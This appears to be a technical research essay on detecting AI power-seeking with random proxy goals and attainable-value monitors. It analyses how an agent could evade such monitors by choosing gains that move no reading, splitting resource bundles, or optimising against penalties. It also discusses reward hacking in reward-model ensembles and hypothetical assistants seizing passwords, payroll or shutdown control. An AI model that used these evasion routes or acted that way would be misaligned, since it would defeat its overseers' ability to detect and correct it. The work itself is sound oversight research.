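Tarsney asks how far "most goals" can be made precise without assuming a particular environment or reward structure. He imagines an agent with randomly generated goals, and assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Such an agent could be at least as likely to choose power as not, more likely to choose it than not, or certain to choose it.

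An agent is certain to choose a position that expands its possibilities in every direction, and more likely than not to choose one that adds some possibilities and removes none. Tarsney also tries a looser definition, which allows relabelling as Turner and colleagues do. Under that definition, the agent is never less likely to choose a larger set of possibilities than a smaller one, but it may be equally likely to choose either.

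He also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The attainable values for ten possible outcomes are as follows.

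| Goal | No control | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Uniform random rewards, on average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

We can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing how easy its goal is to satisfy. An agent that accepts every outcome but one wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that accepts only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it.

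The table is more encouraging for a detector, since every goal in it gains from both kinds of power. But the gains differ greatly in size. If all the proxy goals were hard to satisfy, an overseer would see a change of only 0.01 when the agent acquired a veto, and might well attribute it to estimation error.

These differences disappear as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because every goal then reaches its maximum. Almost absolute power is almost as good, since attainable values change smoothly with the available possibilities. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a real chance of such power than about agents in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and can rule out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. This is a problem for detection, because proxy goals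 agree most about gains so large that it may be too late to respond, and least about the early trades of one advantage for another.

Someone can also have absolute power in this sense without making anyone else worse off. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are so obliging that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. An assistant whose colleagues approve every request would likewise have high attainable values without having taken anything from anyone.

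## How many goals cover the ways of gaining power?

If a resource helps with only some goals, an overseer needs enough proxy goals that the resource helps with at least one of them. The *coverage* of a set of proxy goals is the share of possible gains in power that would raise the attainable value of at least one goal in the set.

### A counting model

The following toy model is an illustration, not a published result. It builds on the earlier case of a resource that adds m new end states to the n an agent could already reach, and so helps with a fraction m/(n + m) of random goals. The proxy goals are independent random rewards, and the attainable value, counted as reward per step, is the best reward among the end states within reach. The chance that k goals all miss the gain is therefore

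(n/(n + m))ᵏ.

| New states as a share of the new total | Chance that one goal registers the gain | Chance that five goals all miss it | Goals needed for a 95% chance of registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (options double) | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

These figures depend only on the gain relative to what the agent already had. Five goals are as likely to detect a doubling from a billion end states as a doubling from ten, so the number of goals doesn't have to grow with the environment.

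Small gains also add up if the overseer compares the agent's position with a fixed starting point. Once the agent's options have grown by a factor of f, the chance that none of k goals has moved is 1/fᵏ. With five goals, the chance that at least one has moved is 50% once the options have grown by 15%, and 95% once they have grown by 82%. Even a single goal has a 90% chance of moving by the time the options have grown tenfold. In this model, then, a finite set of goals eventually detects open-ended acquisition.

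That conclusion relies on three generous assumptions. The goals have to be independent, since eight copies of one goal are no better than one, which may be what happened in SafeLife. The overseer has to know the attainable values exactly. And the new states have to be a random selection, but a capable agent may be able to choose which ones it gains.

### Signals that shrink

An agent's gain can raise a goal's value by too little for anyone to notice. When n is large, the goals whose values rise do so by about 1/n on average, however many states the agent has added. The table shows how the average over all goals changes when an agent doubles its options.

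| End states before doubling | Average best reward before | Average best reward after | Average rise | Goals with room to rise by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.004% |

Adding goals does little to make up for the shrinking rises in score. Suppose the overseer can't measure differences smaller than 0.01. An agent with 1,000 end states can already score above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, on all but about four in every 100,000 random goals. The overseer would need roughly 69,000 goals to have a 95% chance of including even one on which the score could rise measurably, no matter how many more end states the agent gained.

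One remedy is to track how far each goal falls short of its maximum. The average shortfall roughly halves each time the agent's number of end states doubles, for example from about 0.0010 at 1,000 end states to 0.0005 at 2,000. A threshold based on the ratio between successive shortfalls wouldn't lose sensitivity, but the overseer would need estimates accurate to a fraction of a very small number.

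Another remedy is to draw the rewards from a different distribution. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, point out that real-world rewards are sparser than uniform random ones and often follow power laws. Power-law rewards have no upper limit. For example, if the chance of a reward larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x², then once there are many options, each doubling of their number raises the typical best reward by about 41%.

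Sparse rewards work even better in the counting model. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 in about seven end states out of every 10,000, chosen at random, and 0 everywhere else. For any one goal, an agent with 1,000 end states has a 50% chance of having no reward among them. If it then gains another 1,000, it has a 50% chance of having at least one reward among the new ones. The highest reward the agent can reach therefore jumps from 0 to 1 for about a quarter of the goals, and eleven goals give a 95% chance of at least one such jump.

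The difficulty of the goals has to suit the agent, though. An agent with 100,000 end states would already achieve almost all of these goals, and one with ten would hardly ever gain enough to achieve any. The overseer would need goals ranging from easy to nearly impossible. If there were eleven levels of difficulty, each four times as hard as the one before, then eleven goals at each level, or 121 in total, would be enough to detect a doubling anywhere between one end state and a million. This suggests that an overseer would do better to vary the difficulty of the goals than to add more of the same kind.

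### Random goals in a maze

Gladstone AI has released POWERplay, software for estimating POWER in environments small enough to solve exactly. In the company's gridworld experiments, the software drew random rewards, found the best policy for each and averaged the results.

Harris found that a very short-sighted agent in a maze had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. The counting model gives the same order. An agent that looks only one step ahead and can stay put can choose among two cells at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, so its best reward averages 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. For far-sighted agents, POWER was highest near the centre of the maze, because the time needed to reach distant cells mattered more than the number of adjacent cells.

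Harris and a colleague then put two agents in a maze with 31 cells. One represented a human who had learned to act without a capable AI around, and the other represented an AI that had learned the best response to whatever the human did. When the agents couldn't occupy the same cell and both were far-sighted (γ = 0.99), the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. POWER measured with random goals therefore reflected the AI's ability to restrict another agent, although nobody had written a goal about trapping anyone.

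The result depended on the discount factor. When Harris and simonsdsuo varied it, evidence of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. Below that, being able to block the corridor didn't visibly increase the AI's POWER. An overseer using a short horizon could have missed this ability even with a very large number of goals.

The effect also depended on how the rewards were defined. Each reward depended on the positions of both agents, so under many of its random goals the AI earned more reward when the human was in a particular place. If the rewards had depended only on the AI's own cell, trapping the human would have helped mainly by keeping the human out of the way, and the effect would probably have been much smaller.

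Estimating POWER takes more goals than detecting a change does. In one comparison, the human's POWER was 0.640 in one situation and 0.651 in another. If the result for a single goal typically differs from the average by about 0.2, distinguishing these situations reliably would take two or three thousand goals. An overseer looking for a change can measure results for the same goals before and after it, so much of the sampling error cancels out.

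### Goals about the wrong things

An overseer can assign a separate reward to every state in a maze with 31 cells, but not on a company network. There, the overseer has to define goals in terms of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state, such as how many jobs are running or how much disk space is free. A goal might be a weighted sum of ten features, and the overseer can generate any number of goals by drawing the weights at random.

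If a resource doesn't change what the agent can do to any of the ten features, it doesn't change the attainable value of any goal built from them. Suppose an overseer of the company's assistant generates a million goals about which jobs run on the archive server, and the assistant gains access to the payroll system. If payroll access doesn't help the assistant run archive jobs, all million attainable values stay the same. The formula for k independent goals doesn't apply here, because the goals all fail to detect the same resource.

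The features don't have to mention a resource to detect it. Goals about archive jobs would detect money if the assistant could use it to rent a faster server and its performance on those jobs could still improve. A small set of varied features can therefore cover many resources that are useful for getting something else. But the subject matter of the goals can matter much more than their number.

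### A complete set of goals

In a finite environment, a finite set of goals could in principle cover every gain. This follows from how Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options. A policy's *visit distribution* lists how often the agent would be in each state under that policy, with later visits discounted. The policy's value for a goal is the sum of each state's entry multiplied by that state's reward. The goal's attainable value is the highest such sum among the visit distributions available to the agent.

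Some of these options are not the single best choice for any goal. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. Alternating can't be better than staying in either state, because the agent could do at least as well by staying in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option *dominated*. A visit distribution is *nondominated* if it is strictly better than every alternative for at least one goal.

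Turner and colleagues use this distinction to prove theorems about POWER, but it also shows how a complete set of proxy goals would work. If a gain helps with any goal, that goal can serve as its witness. A finite environment has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and these are enough to achieve the attainable value of every goal. So there are only finitely many pairs of option sets that an agent could have before and after a gain, and the overseer could choose one witness for each pair.

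The overseer may need an enormous number of proxy goals. If an agent already has every option except one nondominated visit distribution, gaining that option raises the best achievable value only for goals for which it is strictly the best. No goal can have two strictly best options, so if any nondominated option could be the last one gained, the overseer needs at least one separate goal for each.

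A network with 30 jobs, each either running or stopped, has more than a billion possible configurations. If each configuration is a possible end state, a complete set needs more than a billion goals. In general, there are at most as many visit distributions as policies, and the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For an agent with five actions in a 31-cell maze, that is about 5 × 10²¹, although many of those policies produce identical or dominated visit distributions.

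Most of these goals would guard against trivial gains. An agent that can already bring about a billion configurations is hardly more dangerous when it can bring about one more. Five random goals would probably detect a doubling of that number, if the overseer could measure a change that small. An alarm for large gains can therefore meet a much less demanding standard than completeness.

But a single configuration can matter more than all the others. One of the billion might have the shutdown scheduler stopped and the assistant's own job running. A random goal is no more likely to favour this configuration than any other. If overseers already know that an outcome would be critical, they should write a goal for it instead of relying on a random draw.

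### Gains already within reach

Adding more goals can't help detect the acquisition of a resource that was already easy to obtain. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* bounds how far an attainable value can rise when an agent moves somewhere already within reach, and this bound holds for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1. The table gives the limit as a share of the highest possible attainable value, using the discount factors from the two sets of AUP experiments.

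| Steps needed to reach the new situation | Largest rise in SafeLife (γ = 0.97) | Largest rise in the gridworlds (γ = 0.996) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 4% |
| 100 | 95% | 33% |

Turner and colleagues prove a similar limit for POWER. If an agent can move between two situations in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its POWER in the two situations differs by at most 1 − γ.

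A large, sudden rise therefore indicates something the agent couldn't reliably have obtained soon by itself. An administrator might unexpectedly grant it access, or a risky attempt to break into a system might succeed. If the agent instead steadily takes things it could already reliably obtain, then at a discount factor of 0.996, a hundred steps could raise an attainable value by up to a third of its maximum, with no single step raising it by more than 0.4%. Comparing the agent's current position with a much earlier one is much more informative in this case than checking one step at a time.

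The bound doesn't apply to the variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows, because an agent can suddenly discover how to use a resource that was already available.

### Evaluating many goals after one round of learning

At SafeLife's rate of a million training steps per proxy goal, 299 goals would take 299 million steps. Newer methods are meant to learn about an environment once and then evaluate any number of goals with little extra computation for each.

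These methods belong to *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which a system first learns from records of actions and their results that include no rewards. The system then receives a reward function and has to produce a policy for it without further learning or planning.

One approach learns a policy's *successor features*, the expected discounted future total of each feature, such as the time each job will spend running. If a goal is a weighted sum of features, the policy's value for that goal is the sum of these totals with the same weights. A more general version also learns which policy suits which weights. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a system can represent only goals built from its preset list of features, so an overseer who used it would still have the blind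 spot described above.

*Forward-backward representations* are meant to remove this limit. The system learns the features itself, as two functions that each produce a list of d numbers:

1. The backward function B(s) describes a state that the agent might reach.
2. To describe a goal r, the system multiplies B(s) by the reward r(s) for each state in its records and averages the results. This gives a list of d numbers called z.
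3. The forward function F(s,a,z) describes where the agent will tend to go if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal described by z.
4. Multiplying the matching entries of F and z and adding them up gives an estimate of Q∗(s,a) for the goal.

After training, a new goal requires only an average and a sum, so evaluating 299 goals takes little more computation than evaluating one. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the method can in theory represent any reward function.

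Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that the estimates are exact for all goals only if d is at least the number of combinations of states and actions. With any smaller d, the error in the estimated Q∗ can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. A realistic environment would require a d far too large to use.

The compression also limits how much an overseer gains from using more goals. The estimate represents each goal only by the d numbers in z, so two goals with the same z get the same estimate, even if a new resource helps only one of them. A million goals evaluated this way are therefore much less independent than a million solved one at a time.

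Training can also fail to reach the right answer. The forward function depends on the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the forward function, so the learning target changes during training. Zheng and colleagues tested the method in a world with only three states, where they could calculate the correct values. After 100,000 training steps, its predictions and policies still contained modest errors. Even modest errors could hide the very small rises that would appear in a powerful agent's attainable values.

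Their alternative, one-step FB, learns to predict what follows from the recorded behaviour, and that behaviour stays fixed during training. In the same three-state world, its errors relative to its own target fell to one in ten million or less. On ten sets of simulated control tasks, it performed 24% better on average than the original method.

However, this changes what a detector measures. One-step FB improves on the recorded behaviour only once, by choosing the best next action on the assumption that the recorded behaviour resumes afterwards. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may fall short when the best policy requires several rounds of improvement. Suppose the company network's records show nobody reading a password file and then using the password. Reading the file would appear not to help with the archive job, because the predicted behaviour afterwards would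 not use the password. But the true attainable value would already have risen when the file became readable.

Sparse goals, which produced clear signals in the counting model, are also difficult for these methods. On a set of tasks that involve moving a single cube, forward-backward representations scored 2 and one-step FB scored 3, while the best competing method, which learns distances to goals, scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that one-step FB does poorly on such tasks because each goal rewards only a single target, so the goal has to be represented by the backward function's output for one state. If the overseer's estimator fails to find a way to achieve a difficult goal, its estimate of the attainable value will be low even when the agent could achieve the goal easily.

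The records are another source of error. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the forward-backward method relies on good exploration beforehand, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a system trained on fixed records can make errors when it has to extrapolate beyond them. A gain in power is likely to require such extrapolation. If the assistant has never had administrator access, its records contain little information about what that access makes possible.

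*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reduces the problem by sending the agent where the system's predictions are least certain. The method needs fewer samples than other ways of exploring, but an overseer using it on a live network might have to let the assistant try out its new access to learn how much power that access provides.

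## What optimisation does to a small set of measures

The counts so far assume that an agent gains new possibilities at random. That assumption fails when training penalises proxy readings, because the training reinforces plans that do well on the task and keep the readings low, even if the agent doesn't know the readings exist. An agent can produce the same effect without that training if it considers many plans and drops the ones it expects to trigger an alarm.

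A toy example shows how selection can defeat a strong correlation. Suppose that, among the plans an agent might follow, the power a plan gains and the rise it causes in a monitor's reading are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. Plans that gain 1.8 standard deviations more power than average then typically have readings about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Suppose also that power helps with the task, and that a search goes through a million plans for the most powerful one whose reading is no higher than average. That plan also gains about 1.8 standard deviations more power than average, but its reading looks ordinary. The correlation across the million plans is still 0.9, but the search has selected a rare exception. The monitor does limit the power gained, since the most powerful of the million plans gains about 4.9 standard deviations more than average.

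### Gains an agent can choose

The counting model shows the same effect with proxy goals. Suppose an agent can reach 100 end states and an overseer watches 30 fixed random rewards. A new state has a 100/101 chance of failing to beat the present best on any one goal. The share of new states that beat it on none of the 30 goals is therefore, on average,

(100/101)³⁰ ≈ 74%.

If the agent gained 100 new states at random, the chance that no goal's reading would change is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. But an agent that can pick its states individually can take as many as it likes from the 74% that affect no reading.

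The agent loses little reward by taking only states that go undetected. Suppose 1,000 new states are available and the agent's own goal is another independent random reward. The best reward it can get at the start is, on average, about 0.0099 below the maximum. Taking all 1,000 states would reduce this shortfall to 0.0009, and taking only the undetected ones would reduce it to 0.0012.

| Fixed goals | New states that move no goal, if the agent starts with 100 | New states that move no goal, if it starts with 10,000 | Chance that a random doubling moves no goal |
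|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.95% | 3% |
| 30 | 74% | 99.7% | one in a billion |
| 300 | 5% | 97% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 90% | practically zero |

The number of goals an overseer needs to detect chosen gains grows roughly in proportion to the number of states the agent can already reach. If the gains are random, the number doesn't depend on how strong the agent already is.

The model makes it too easy for the agent to avoid detection, because real resources come in bundles, and a password or a budget makes many states reachable at once. If each resource adds 10 random states, only 6% of resources move none of the 30 goals. If each adds 100, the agent would have to search about a billion resources to find one that moves none. A fixed set of goals is therefore good at detecting resources that are general and indivisible. But an agent can break up a bundle by taking a resource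 and giving up the parts that would move the goals, as the assistant did when its script copied a password and then refused further instructions.

### Fresh goals and secret goals

The states in the unseen 74% are special only relative to the 30 goals the agent avoided. If the overseer draws 30 new random rewards after the agent has taken 100 such states, each new goal has a 50% chance of having its best state among them. The chance that none of the 30 detects the gain is again about one in a billion.

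An overseer who draws the goals afterwards has no earlier readings for them. To measure a change, the overseer must work out what the agent could have achieved for each new goal in its old situation, which requires a detailed record or model of that situation. Without one, the overseer can only compare the average for one batch of goals before the gain with the average for a different batch after it. In this example the average would rise by 0.005, only about two and a half times the typical sampling error with 30 goals in each batch.

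An overseer could also draw new goals at every training step. On average, the penalty would then apply to changes across the whole distribution of goals, and a plan could escape it only by leaving nearly all of them unaffected. This closes the gap in the counting model, but new goals still miss resources that affect none of the overseer's chosen features, and abilities that a subagent holds but doesn't use for those goals.

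Keeping a fixed set of goals secret takes less effort, but it protects the set only if the readings never influence the agent. A training penalty favours plans that avoid changing the readings, whether or not the agent knows the goals. Secrecy does help against an agent that would deliberately plan around the goals if it knew them, as long as it can't infer them from past penalties or alarms.

### Correlations that hold only for ordinary behaviour

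*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on a proxy measure but fails to achieve what the designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it as the loss of a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

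One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly this can go:

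(change in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (change in proxy reward)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. For each state and action, we can divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

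The theorem applies to a power monitor if power replaces the true reward and the monitor's reading replaces the proxy, with both signs reversed. If the average reading hasn't changed, the theorem caps how much the agent's average power can have risen. The table gives the cap, in standard deviations, for an agent that now spends all its time in what used to be a small part of its behaviour.

| Correlation between reading and power in ordinary behaviour | Agent keeps to a former 50% of behaviour | Agent keeps to a former 10% | Agent keeps to a former 1% |
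|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

A better monitor lowers the cap, but unusual behaviour raises it quickly, and there is no cap if the agent enters states that the base policy never visited. For example, an assistant that has never held an administrator password enters such states as soon as it takes one. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when an agent acquires a new kind of power.

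Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, including the traffic simulator and a language model trained on human preferences. Optimising the proxy without restraint gave a worse result than the base policy in all five, but adding a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy made the result better than the base policy's in every case.

The penalty's effect depended on what it compared. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the base policy scored about −73,000 and unrestrained optimisation scored −599,000. Penalising differences in the states and actions the policy visited gave a score of −48,000, while penalising only differences in its choice of actions gave about −75,000. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change in action, but it eventually takes a patient's glucose far outside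 the healthy range. Resource acquisition can build up in the same way, through steps that each look normal.

### Attributes that no measure mentions

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose objective includes only J of the L attributes of the world that people care about, where J is less than L. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so once resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

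Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which this is disastrous. Suppose that, for any level of human utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then for every incomplete objective and every level of utility, optimisation eventually takes people below that level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so the theorem identifies exactly when incompleteness always has this result. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers choose or which algorithm the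 agent uses.

On the company network, people might want archive jobs to finish and to keep control of the servers, the payroll system and the shutdown schedule. Suppose the assistant earns reward only for finishing jobs and leaving the servers under human control. The first theorem implies that it ends up taking as much control of payroll and the shutdown schedule as it can. This depends on the resource assumption, because if control of payroll gives the assistant nothing it can use for jobs, optimisation doesn't push it to take that control. The theorems also cover only where unlimited optimisation ends, not how soon it gets there.

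Proxy goals have an advantage over the measures in this model, because attainable value can depend on a resource that no goal mentions. That makes it harder for anything to go completely unmeasured, but the agent can still make changes that barely affect the readings. Suppose the readings vary smoothly, the agent can make small, independent adjustments to 100 things, and the overseer takes 30 readings. Then at least 70 independent combinations of adjustments leave all the readings unchanged to a first approximation. A penalty gives the agent a reason to find those combinations, which it doesn't have in ordinary behaviour.

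Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the room for reward hacking grows as agents get more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another. If every pair adds one, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. Developers who check five dimensions per tool would then cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

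Their model treats each reading as covering one dimension, so it probably understates what a proxy goal can detect. They reply to a similar objection that a single score controls behaviour in only one direction, however sophisticated the evaluator that produces it. That fairly describes how a score affects an agent trained against it. It is less relevant to a monitor that only observes, because one number can respond to thousands of different events when nothing is acting to keep it constant.

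#### Changing the measure over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse what happens if people replace the objective at regular intervals, which is the closest published theory to drawing fresh goals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because before the next update the agent could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the objective leaves out for a tiny gain on one it includes. The only safe choice is then to switch the agent off immediately.

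The result improves if the agent lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as its gains require. People can then guarantee progress by putting the attributes they care about most at that moment into each new objective. The agent must also change the world slowly relative to how often people update the objective, and must not interfere with the updates. A software agent that can copy a password in one step might easily change the world too quickly. The theorem also assumes that people choose attributes by importance, so it doesn't show that replacing them at random would work.

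### Several reward models at once

The closest experimental evidence on optimising against several measures at once comes from training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To make the scores harder to exploit, they can combine several reward models into an ensemble.

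Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning five pretrained networks five times each. The pretrained networks differed only in their random seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers optimised against one of them, reward models from the other pretrained networks scored the resulting answers much lower than that model did, and the gap grew during training.

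Ensembles of five reward models helped. In one summarisation test, the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an unoptimised one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when the ensemble's models were built from the same pretrained network, and 90% when they were built from different ones.

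But some errors were common to all members of the ensemble. When the researchers trained a dialogue assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly half, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored quality, and became short and left out numbers when it scored factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

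A more recent experiment shows how this can develop over a long training run. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

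The researchers then averaged the judgments of four different models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model being trained found wording that most of the evaluators accepted. This is worrying for anyone relying on an early test of a monitor, because the reward and the true accuracy rose together for a long period before the collapse, and nothing in the ensemble's scores showed that it was coming.

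These experiments differ from the proxy-goal case in two ways. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, whereas proxy goals are supposed to be unrelated. Training also pushes an ensemble's scores up, while an agent under a penalty has reason to keep its proxy readings unchanged. With either kind of measure, though, optimisation pushes towards behaviour that the fixed set misjudges, and in both studies it produced such behaviour.

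### Averaging, or taking the largest reading

One reply is that averaging is the wrong way to combine measures. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that a policy can exploit an ensemble's average score through a single member that scores the policy too highly. If the ensemble uses its lowest score instead, one member that doesn't overestimate the policy is enough to prevent this.

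The cautious choice for a power monitor is to use the *largest* rise across the goals, since the danger is underestimating power. An average could hide a jump in a single goal.

Taking the largest rise can't help when no goal responds, as happens for 74% of new states in the counting model. The results for reward models are also less encouraging than the argument suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six methods, including the average and the minimum, for using five evaluators to choose among 32 solutions to mathematics problems. None clearly did better than the average, though the test was small and the model solved only 3% of the problems.

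### Measures with different errors

Another reply is to use measures that fail in different ways. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models, from seven developers, that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations on a product-labelling task were worth about 2.6 votes. Their errors had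 a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helped only partly.

Random proxy goals might do better, because an overseer can draw their rewards independently. The independence disappears if one network estimates all the attainable values, or if all the goals use the same features. The original argument for a small set is that a few goals are enough if attainable values rise and fall together. But the more closely they do, the less an overseer learns by adding another goal, and extra goals provide protection only if they don't all miss the same gains.

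Checking whether the measures agree also can't reveal errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. For any set of scores, if the true quality of each answer is lower than assumed by an amount that varies between answers, and every evaluator's error on that answer is higher by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. An overseer whose 30 proxy goals all show no change therefore can't tell from those readings whether there was no gain or a gain that all 30 missed.

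Some outside source of truth is necessary, but a small one may be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy no longer collapsed, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Only the evaluator saw these answers, so the model in training presumably couldn't tell which of its own answers the evaluator would check properly. For a power monitor, the equivalent would be staged cases in which the overseers already know what the agent gained. These would help only with the kinds of gain that somebody thought to stage.

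### Limiting the optimisation

The damage from errors in the measures depends on how hard something searches for them. Afrin and Shihab show that if a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the expected error in its favour is at most √(2v · ln K), where v is the variance of the combined error and the errors have suitably thin tails. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this limit by only 41%. The result extends to a search that learns from earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same conditions given everything the search has already seen. They say that it doesn't cover training in which this fails.

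Errors in the reward can matter much more in training. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how reward errors affect the best possible model under this penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by one point and rates another correctly. The ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is then e^(1/λ) times what it would be after training on the true reward. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. The paper also proves that a larger ensemble of reward models brings the trained model closer to the one that the ensemble's average rating would produce, so a bias shared by all the members remains however large the ensemble is.

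Keeping an agent close to its original behaviour would protect a power monitor in the same way, but it would also make the monitor less necessary. Using a new power generally means behaving in new ways, so a tight enough limit on changes in behaviour would restrain the agent even without proxy goals. A looser limit lets the agent be useful, but also lets it find ways of gaining power that the proxy goals don't detect.

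### Keeping the monitor out of training

An overseer can avoid much of this pressure by never training on the monitor's readings. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, proposes scoring each version of a policy twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers the policy never encountered. For proxy goals, the overseer would penalise changes on one set of goals and measure changes on another. If the changes are much larger on the second set, the agent has learned to avoid changes on the training goals rather than to avoid gaining power.

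The comparison works only if the two sets have different blind spots. Results from before training can also mislead, because a proxy has to be reliable wherever optimisation leads, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's own outputs as training proceeds. For a power monitor, this again requires an independent way to establish what the agent can do.

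A monitor kept out of training can still influence which agent developers release. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the lowest reading, the error this can introduce is, by Afrin and Shihab's formula, less than half of what a search through a million candidates allows, so the monitor should keep most of its value. If they instead keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops raising an alarm, its readings become part of the training.

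## Can a usable alarm be built from attainable value?

The idea of an alarm that monitors an AI system and stops it is older than attainable utility preservation. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word "tripwires" for mechanisms that automatically detect and react to containment failures and attempted transgressions. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, developers test the system's behaviour, abilities or content without its knowledge, and switch it off if a result passes a set limit. Developers can also use a "honey pot", a temptation that exposes an untrustworthy system.

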